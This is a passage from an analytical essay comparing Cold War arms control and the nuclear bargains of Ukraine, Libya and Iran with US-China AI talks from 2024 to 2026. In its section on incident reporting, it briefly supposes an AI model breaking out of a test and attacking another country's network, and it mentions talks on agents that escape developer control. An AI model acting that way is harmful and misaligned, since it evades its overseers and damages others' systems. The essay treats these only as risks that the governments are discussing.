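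Pressure also does not explain why Gorbachev went further than the Americans asked. In March 1987 the Soviet Union proposed inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the United States was prepared to accept on its own territory. A government that was only yielding to pressure would have offered as little as it could.

Gorbachev also used arms control against opponents at home. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages, starting by halving long-range weapons and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. The General Staff had written the plan and thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it. According to his spokesman Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev adopted it partly to trap his generals into supporting deep cuts. The American officials who drafted the zero option in 1981 had also expected a refusal, and so had Kissinger when he proposed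 limiting ABMs to the capitals, but an offer made for show can become a treaty if the other side accepts it.

The pressure gave the United States something to trade and helped determine the terms. But it produced an agreement only when Moscow had a leader who wanted one for his own reasons and could overrule his army. This weakens the case for widening the American lead to get an AI deal, because a wider lead might bring two or three years of stalemate before any concessions.

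### How Chinese strategists read the episode

McGuire says that Chinese military texts blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet decline, but he doesn't name the texts. The best source on Chinese military thinking is *The Science of Military Strategy* (2013), which 35 scholars at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote for Chinese officers. *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy* (Kulacki 2015) translates its main passages on nuclear weapons.

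They confirm part of McGuire's account. The book describes arms control as a "struggle" that large nuclear powers use to protect their superiority and weaken their rivals. It warns that limits would affect China's small forces more visibly than larger ones, and that China should not act hastily. But it also says that China should support arms control because it helps prevent nuclear war and saves money. It attributes Soviet and American restraint in the arms race to both countries' discovery that a large nuclear war "has no winner", rather than to Soviet weakness or bad bargaining.

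It describes nuclear strength as the basis for negotiation and advises China to build up its forces to gain the initiative later, much as the Soviet Union did between 1967 and 1972. China has acted in line with this advice. When the Trump administration asked it in 2019 to join talks with Russia, it refused, saying that its arsenal was far smaller and that the two larger powers should make deep cuts first. According to Wu, outside estimates of China's warheads rose from 240 in 2011 to 350 in 2020, and in 2021 the Pentagon predicted at least 1,000 by 2030.

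Ge Jun, an officer and researcher in the Chinese military, has studied the smaller Soviet–American agreements on notification and reassurance. CSIS's *Translation Category*, a summary of translated Chinese writing, says he recommends similar measures with the United States but wants each side's concessions to be roughly equal. That condition would rule out a treaty like INF, at least if the two sides measured concessions by the number of missiles.

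Civilian scholars are less suspicious. Guo (2019), in *美国退出《中导条约》的动因与影响浅析*, calls the INF Treaty a milestone in arms control and a pillar of strategic stability. Wu lists Gorbachev's concessions without calling them a mistake and urges China to overcome its fear of arms control, though he warns that a state can harm itself by conceding too much just to get an agreement signed. These views may not be typical, since the Carnegie Endowment (2018) found deep scepticism about arms control in Beijing. Many strategists there saw it as power politics, and some believed that Washington and Moscow had both long been secretly preparing to leave the INF Treaty.

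Military and civilian writers agree more closely about inspection. *The Science of Military Strategy* says that keeping rivals uncertain about the size and timing of a Chinese counterattack makes a small force a better deterrent. Wu wants China to publish the approximate number of its warheads, but he considers inspections like those in the Soviet–American treaties unsuitable because China hides and moves its missiles to protect them. He also writes that the United States wants to restrict China's conventional missiles but has not made clear what it would offer in return.

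## Ukraine, Libya and Iran: what followed nuclear concessions by weaker states

The Soviet Union gave up its medium-range missiles in 1987 but still had thousands of other nuclear weapons to protect it if the United States broke its word. Ukraine, Libya and Iran had much less protection. Each gave up nuclear weapons or nuclear technology in a bargain with far stronger states, and foreign forces later attacked all three.

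A broken promise hurts the weaker state less if that state can take back its concession or rebuild what it gave up. Iran rebuilt its uranium programme within a few years after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, but Ukraine could not get its warheads back.

### Ukraine's warheads and who controlled them

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. In *The Trilateral Process*, the former American diplomat Steven Pifer (2011) counts about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads, more than Britain, France and China had together, and another 2,500 tactical (shorter-range) ones.

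Ukraine held these weapons but probably could not have fired the missiles on its own. Both governments said a launch required orders from Russian headquarters and from the Ukrainian president, though American officials thought Ukraine might be able to get around this requirement. In autumn 1993 those officials were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads in storage, although the Russians had removed the firing devices. Ukraine could therefore keep Russia from collecting the warheads, which gave it enough leverage to bargain.

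Soon after independence, Ukrainian officers and officials spent a day working out what it would take to keep a nuclear force. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, which for many would end before 2000. Ukraine had no test site, and building its own nuclear industry would have cost billions of dollars. The government decided to give the weapons up but did not publish the review, perhaps to protect its bargaining position.

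Ukraine gave up the tactical warheads first, without payment. President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers in March 1992 because he could not tell whether Russia was dismantling the warheads, then resumed them within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch. By May nearly all the tactical warheads had left Ukraine. The strategic warheads remained, and the United States badly wanted them removed, partly because Russia would not let a new arms treaty take effect until Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons.

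On 14 January 1994 Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a deal with these terms:

- Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia.
- Russia would pay for the enriched uranium in them with fuel rods for Ukrainian power stations.
- The United States would give at least $175 million towards dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers.
- The United States, Russia and Britain would give Ukraine security assurances once it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

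In a private letter, Yeltsin also promised to compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads. Russia planned to do this by writing off part of Ukraine's gas debt. He kept the promise quiet so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same. Ukraine had received nothing for these warheads in 1992 and was paid only because it still had other warheads to withhold.

Ukraine and Russia made their deliveries at the same time. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads and Russia fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. If Russia had stopped sending fuel, Ukraine would still have had about 1,700 strategic warheads. Each side could check the other by counting what arrived. When the Russian atomic ministry could not afford to start, Washington advanced it $60 million. The last warhead had left by 1 June 1996. A White House fact sheet from that day, in Atomic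 Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), puts American aid at almost $400 million, more than twice the promised minimum.

### Why the Budapest assurances were weak

Ukraine had asked for a treaty that guaranteed its security, and American officials refused. In American usage, a guarantee commits a country to defend another, as NATO members must defend each other. An assurance is mainly a promise about one's own behaviour. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so the American negotiators stated for the record that "guarantee" in those languages meant "assurance" in English. The Ukrainian and Russian delegations agreed.

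In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty*, signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it or use economic pressure to control it. They promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council only if an aggressor used nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto any action there. In every other case they only had to consult. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it and did not oblige anyone to send troops or arms.

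Ukraine might have got more for its nuclear arsenal if Washington had been willing to give it. *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) describes archival research by a scholar named Bogden, who found that American officials blocked Kyiv's attempts to trade the arsenal for real security guarantees and lobbied European governments to keep Ukraine out of security arrangements outside NATO.

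Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. President Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv the month before had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. When Ukraine asked for the consultations that the Budapest Memorandum provided for, Russia did not attend. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, nearly 20 years after signing it, but registration gave it no new way to enforce it. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, which was more than the memorandum required, though Polskie Radio, the Polish public broadcaster, faults the other signatories for doing too little.

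Russia delivered the fuel it owed while Ukraine still had warheads. Eighteen years after the last warhead left, Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders. In 2011, Pifer still called the process a diplomatic success and suggested that its lessons might help with North Korea and Iran.

### Libya disarms first

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought a bomb design and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Most of the centrifuges were still unassembled, and Libya was years away from a bomb.

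Libya took nearly all the nuclear steps before it received most of its rewards. In January 2004 American aircraft carried the designs and the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee, and a ship took most of the rest in March. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked the work alongside American and British experts. The United States lifted most trade sanctions in 2004 but waited until 2006 to restore full diplomatic relations and take Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, complained that he had received too little. In late 2009 he held up the last shipment of highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms, for a month, but by then he had almost nothing else to withhold.

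The United States had not promised in writing to protect Gaddafi's government, although President George W. Bush had said that Libya could regain a secure place among nations. When Libyans rebelled in February 2011, President Obama froze the government's assets within two weeks. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with China and Russia abstaining, and American, British and French forces began bombing. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

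Three days after the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said the United States had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. Officials in Pyongyang reacted so angrily that Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un. North Korea's statements are poor evidence that Libya changed its policy, because the country had already tested two nuclear bombs by 2009 and needed a public reason to keep its weapons. But they show how easily a government can cite Libya as a reason to refuse any concession.

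### The Iran deal and the American withdrawal

In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Before it received any relief from the main sanctions, it had to:

- cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100
- reduce its uranium stock to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for a power station but far too little for a bomb
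- remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium, and fill it with concrete

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put its surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA seal. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. The IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016, and sanctions relief began the same day.

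The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out that Iran was complying with the agreement when Trump left it in May 2018. The United States restored all its sanctions within 180 days. The agreement had protected the stronger states much better than it protected Iran. Any one of the major powers could bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto if Iran cheated, while Iran could only stop complying if the United States left.

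Iran kept to the limits for another 14 months while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. It exceeded the cap on its stock of enriched uranium in July 2019. About a year and a half later, in January 2021, it was enriching to 20 percent again, its highest level before the deal, and in April it reached 60 percent. Iran could replace the uranium it had sent to Russia because it still had the centrifuges and the skills. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

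On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium.

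### The war of 2026 and the failed memorandum

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during new negotiations. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States blockaded Iranian shipping. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June that gave them 60 days to agree on a final deal.

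The memorandum reversed the order of the 2015 deal. In the text printed in Axios' *READ* (2026), nuclear talks could start only after the two countries had begun to carry out the terms on ending the war, reopening the strait, lifting the blockade, allowing oil sales and releasing frozen Iranian funds. Iran made few new nuclear commitments in advance. It repeated its pledge not to build a bomb, agreed to leave its programme as it was during the talks, and accepted in principle that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium. The United States would help raise $300 billion for reconstruction and end all sanctions, but only as part of the final deal.

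American officials still controlled the early benefits. In a briefing quoted by KQ2 (2026), one of them described the arrangement as "a dial" that Washington could turn up as Iran behaved better. The memorandum called for waivers on oil exports until sanctions ended, but the US Treasury's licence ran only to 21 August (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Fighting resumed two weeks after the announcement, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

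The Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran both broke the ceasefire during the 60 days and hardly discussed nuclear issues. On 18 August, the day after the deadline, Trump said the blockade remained in full force, although the memorandum had required it to end within 30 days. In October he accepted some of Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait and starting nuclear talks. The association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) reports that Iran called this inadequate, while Trump's officials wanted concrete nuclear concessions.

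The dispute over the uranium is about reversibility. Trump wants Iran to send it abroad even after diluting it. The head of Iran's security council has refused to let it leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The standard formula for enrichment work shows how much this matters. If the waste contains 0.3 percent of the fissile isotope, one kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, the usual grade for weapons, takes about:

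- 193 units of work from natural uranium
- 69 units from uranium at 3.67 percent
- 4.5 units from uranium at 60 percent

Diluting the stock to 3.67 percent would therefore multiply the remaining enrichment work by about 15, but almost two thirds of the total would already be done. If Iran sent the uranium abroad, it would have to start again from natural uranium. Either way it would need working centrifuges, and it lost most of those in 2025.

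By December there was no deal. On 12 November Trump posted that the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic outside the Isfahan tunnels, where it thinks Iran stores much of its enriched uranium, and asked to inspect them. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks were possible if Washington was serious, and that the June memorandum could be the basis for them. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) also quotes an Iranian naval commander as saying the strait was still closed, with five or six ships a day passing through instead of more than 3,600 a month.

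Iran's main leverage is now the Strait of Hormuz. In September the Arms Control Association saw no concerted effort to rebuild the nuclear programme but did see Tehran tightening its control over shipping. Iran can close the strait again after any agreement, so reopening it is a more reversible concession than giving up uranium.

### Whether the concessions caused the attacks

Many people in Ukraine now regret giving up the warheads, and some officials in the first Bush administration wanted Ukraine to keep them as protection against Russia. Secretary of State James Baker disagreed, and nobody in the government challenged him. Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to turn the arsenal into a force it could use and maintain. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) calls the warheads "deteriorating" and lists international standing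 among what Ukraine received for them. Some officials in Kyiv also believed that other countries would not let Ukraine keep nuclear weapons and stay independent.

Russia has not invaded Kazakhstan or Belarus, which also disarmed and received similar assurances from Russia. Kazakhstan gave up 104 of the largest Soviet missiles and 40 bombers, and Belarus gave up 81 mobile missiles. Russia's quarrel with Ukraine over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and Ukrainian independence began before the warheads left Ukraine. Ukraine's disarmament made an attack less dangerous for Russia, but it probably did not give Russia its reason to attack.

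The immediate cause of the 2011 intervention in Libya was a rebellion that Gaddafi threatened to crush. Had he kept his nuclear programme, which consisted largely of unassembled parts, it might not have produced a bomb by then. He still had several tonnes of mustard gas, which did not deter the intervention. A working bomb might have deterred it, but North Korea's argument holds only if Libya would have built one in time.

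Iran's case is different because nobody bombed its nuclear plants while it kept to the limits. The 2025 attack came after Iran had rebuilt enough to alarm its enemies but not enough to deter them. This suggests that a state that can rebuild only slowly may be in the most danger while rebuilding. But Iran exceeded the limits only after the United States had withdrawn from the deal, so the broken promise contributed to the attack even if the original concession did not.

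These three bargains are famous because they ended badly. By contrast, South Africa dismantled six bombs around 1990, and nobody attacked it afterwards. The three cases therefore show that stronger states sometimes break their promises, but not how often.

### What each side could take back

| Weaker state's concession | Could it rebuild? | What it received | Could the stronger side take it back? |
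|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's warheads | Only with a new nuclear industry | Reactor fuel, debt relief and aid | Not after delivery |
| Ukraine's warheads | Only with a new nuclear industry | A promise to respect its borders | Yes, by attacking |
| Libya's equipment and designs | Only by finding a new supplier, since Khan's network had closed | Trade, access to its assets and diplomatic relations | Yes; the asset freeze took less than two weeks |
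| Iran's limits on enrichment | Yes, in about a year and a half | Suspended sanctions | Yes, within 180 days |

Ukraine got lasting value from the fuel it burned and the debts it no longer owed. Libya's and Iran's benefits depended on decisions that Washington could reverse by executive order. American chip export licences work the same way. Even Iran, which rebuilt fastest, took about three times as long to recover its position as the United States took to restore sanctions. Some of the delay was Iran's choice, since it raised its enrichment in steps to pressure Europe.

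A more formal text would not have solved this. The Security Council endorsed the 2015 agreement, and Trump left it anyway. The 2026 memorandum provides for another binding resolution for the final deal. Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel worked because each side's deliveries depended on the other's, which reduced the commitment problem while Ukraine still had warheads to send. No similar exchange backed the promise about Ukraine's borders after 1996.

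The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found that in wars between 1816 and 1944, great powers broke their alliance commitments more often than smaller states did. Many of the breaches followed a change in the balance of power or in how one of the countries was governed. Arms agreements may differ from alliances, but a change of leader mattered in all three of these bargains. Putin broke the assurances Yeltsin had given Ukraine, Obama helped to overthrow Gaddafi after Bush had made the deal with him, and Trump abandoned the limits on Iran that Obama had agreed to. The memorandum of June 2026 failed much sooner, while the two presidents who had signed it were still in office.

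## Talks between the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and the two countries' presidents met five times between then and November 2026. They agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, other major military operations. They also set up a dialogue on AI and promised to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither government accepted a limit on the AI it may build. The United States relaxed some of its chip controls in these years, but it got rare earths and money in return.

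### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Before the meeting, American officials said their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards, the White House said it had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the [People's Republic of China]". The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The delegations did not meet again before Biden left office.

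Biden and Xi made the first joint commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had wanted this commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made the same one in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly invited China and Russia to follow. As recently as September, China had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI in Seoul that contained a similar principle.

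China probably gave up little by agreeing. Neither government seems to have wanted an AI to launch its nuclear weapons, and no inspector could check how a president decides whether to launch them.

The statement did not settle the dispute over chips. In Lima, Xi told Biden that China's "development right" was one of four red lines, along with Taiwan, democracy and human rights, and China's political system. On 2 December the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to China. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use.

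### Busan and Beijing

Under President Trump, AI was at first a minor item in trade talks. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China had announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent and suspended, also for a year, a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In China's account of the meeting, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, in a list that included fighting infectious disease and money laundering. Trump told reporters they had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

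When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed in principle to create a Board of Trade. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the board's job is to negotiate tariff cuts on goods that neither government treats as strategic, which excludes advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the summit, but the trade talks did not include a session on AI until September.

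### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

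China did not say at first whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, its commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. In China's account of the talks, cited in Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump accepted the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

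| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not confined to systems that far surpass the best humans. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text does not use it, and neither did China's foreign ministry two days later. This disagreement is harmless in a plan to exchange views, but it would matter in a treaty limiting "super intelligence", because the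 parties would have to define what they were limiting.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A definition will be hard to agree on because reporting a serious failure reveals something about what a government's systems can do. If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese network, a useful warning would have to describe the model's methods. A high threshold for reporting would keep more secrets but delay warnings. Inspections raise the same difficulty, though with incident reports each government decides what to disclose.

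The United States proposed the channel, and China accepted it without getting chips onto the agenda. In return, China got a regular dialogue between equals, which it values for its own sake. The White House quickly set limits on this dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

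The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit with no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

After the Manhattan talks, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks, including AI agents that escape control (Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026)). People close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account of China's state broadcaster, that there had been little time in September and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November.

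On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. A week later the talks were still pending. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

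Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it. If they did not meet, the only AI exchange in November was between Trump and Xi. That might satisfy the wording of the September agreement, in which the two sides promised only an "exchange", but it is less than the session on testing and incidents that both had described.

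### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI.

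Bessent described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover little more than the decision to start a war or a large offensive. The two governments published matching statements in 2024, but the best-known source for this agreement is a television interview. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

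The Shenzhen understanding nominally extends the nuclear commitment to other military uses of AI, which McGuire had not expected, but it may not restrict any weapon that either side is building. The Pentagon already requires its commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. In 2022 China told United Nations negotiators that it would ban only autonomous weapons with several extreme features, including that humans could not stop them once launched. In February 2026 both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

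Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect competition. He argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two countries had therefore agreed on a rule for using AI in war while the United States openly intended to stay ahead in developing it.

### What the United States got for its chips

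American chip controls changed at least seven times between the Lima meeting and the Shenzhen meeting:

| Date | Change in the controls | What the United States got in return |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightened: high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Tightened: sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China need a licence | Nothing at first |
| July 2025 | Relaxed: H20 sales may resume | Rare-earth magnets, and later a promise of 15 percent of the revenue |
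| September 2025 | Tightened: restrictions extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Nothing at first |
| November 2025 | Relaxed: the rule on subsidiaries suspended for a year | A one-year suspension of China's new rare-earth controls |
| December 2025 | Relaxed: approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200 | 25 percent of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Tightened: Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres | Nothing |

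American officials described the H20 decision as a trade. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had put the chip in the deal "with the magnets", and Bessent called it a "negotiating chip". A month earlier, Bessent had told senators there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. The suspension of the rule on subsidiaries was also part of a bargain over rare earths. But neither government announced a Chinese promise in return for the H200, although Trump said Xi had responded positively.

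China did not agree to limit its AI in any of these cases. One reason is that a shortage of magnets was already stopping production at American factories in 2025, so ending it had an immediate and obvious benefit. A Chinese promise to train smaller models would have been hard to check, and its value would have depended on what China might otherwise have built. The Trump administration also opposed limits on AI in principle, so it had little reason to trade export licences for them. In September 2026 it kept chips out of the AI talks.

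The United States does not seem to have offered China chips in exchange for limits on AI, so we can't infer from these deals whether China would accept such an offer. But the deals do show that export controls are negotiable. Two of the three relaxations came within seven months of the restrictions they reversed, which makes it harder for Washington to claim that the remaining controls are purely a matter of national security. China may have concluded that it can get more chips by restricting rare earth exports than by offering to slow its AI development.

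It is less clear how much the Chinese government wants finished American chips. The H200 has about six times the computing power of the H20 and was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence in November 2026. Yet Bessent reported a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. Smuggling and rentals suggest that Chinese AI companies are keener to use American hardware than their government is to let them depend on it. Permission to buy more H200s might therefore be a weak inducement for Beijing, even if Chinese developers would welcome it.

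The new rule does, however, restrict rented computing power, the largest source in ChinaTalk's count. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Commerce Department announced its measures on 16 November, and the rule took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met, so progress in the AI talks had evidently not won China a delay.

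The rule also raises the same problem Iran faced, that promises can be reversed. The United States can't easily take back a chip that has reached a Chinese data centre, but it can cut off a rented one by changing its regulations. If Washington offered computing power in return for AI limits, Beijing would have good reason to prefer delivered chips, or the tools to make its own.

The main trade bargain, a tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls, was due to end on 10 November 2026. Negotiators discussed an extension in September, but after the Shenzhen meeting the truce's future still seemed to depend on a fourth summit, in Miami in mid-December.

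### What Beijing says it wants

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a description of American export controls. It also asks states and companies that provide AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve.

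In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of any global system for governing AI. On 28 September 2026, two days after the Washington outcome became public, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that position and called for fair and reasonable governance. He said China was willing to keep talking with the United States to spread the benefits of AI and to build a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and equality.

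These principles would make some agreements hard for China to sign. A treaty that fixed China's computing power at a tenth of America's would contradict the equal right to develop AI. Foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be hard to reconcile with its commitment to sovereignty. Japan accepted a lower naval limit in 1922 partly because it could show the public a concession it had received in return. China's government, which has described development as a red line, would need a concession at least as visible. The most obvious is an end to some of the chip controls.

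China's principles also suit a lagging power. A norm against export controls would help it catch up, and a larger role for the United Nations would bring in many developing countries that share its interest in access to technology. China does not follow the norm against export controls itself, since it uses its own controls on rare earths to disrupt supply chains and put pressure on other governments. But it has held the same position under two American presidents, so a negotiator should probably treat it as more than an opening bid.

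China has lately asked for more than the United States has on the rules themselves. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed what the November session could cover. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it doesn't. Other countries would also have a say. The list is not an official negotiating text, but it covers much more than the channel for alerts that Bessent described.

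The bargaining theory predicts this pattern, because a follower that expects to lose a race should want rules more than the leader does. But the rules China has asked for would require it to give up little. None would restrict training or the release of model weights, and American companies, which run the strongest models, might have the most to report.

### How much the talks should attempt

Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment have tended to favour modest aims. Some want narrow technical exchanges, for example on how to test models for dangerous abilities. Others prefer parallel domestic action, with each country regulating its own developers for its own reasons and telling the other what it has done. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October 2026 where the speakers again concentrated on practical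 ways to run the dialogue.

The case for a modest goal, such as a technical exchange, is that both governments could accept it. Trump rejects global rules, China rejects technology restrictions, and neither government has shown any sign of admitting inspectors to its data centres. A technical exchange requires none of these. Neither side has to compensate the other, because both gain from knowing how to keep a model from helping terrorists or escaping its developers. If one government later breaks off the talks, the other keeps what it has learned.

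Technical exchange could also make more ambitious bargains easier to reach, because joint tests might persuade a confident leading state that the race is dangerous. Washington can dismiss a warning from Beijing as self-interested, but it would find it harder to dismiss a result that its own experts helped produce. The experts would have to choose their tests carefully, since a method for finding a model's dangerous abilities can also help a developer improve them.

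Parallel domestic action is harder to rely on because the two countries regulate AI differently. Since 2023 China has required developers to register many public AI services and assess their security, though its rules mainly control content. The US federal government has resisted comparable requirements. California state senator Jerry McNerney told the Chinese outlet Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that his state could act first and build trust for wider cooperation. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state cannot negotiate for the United States.

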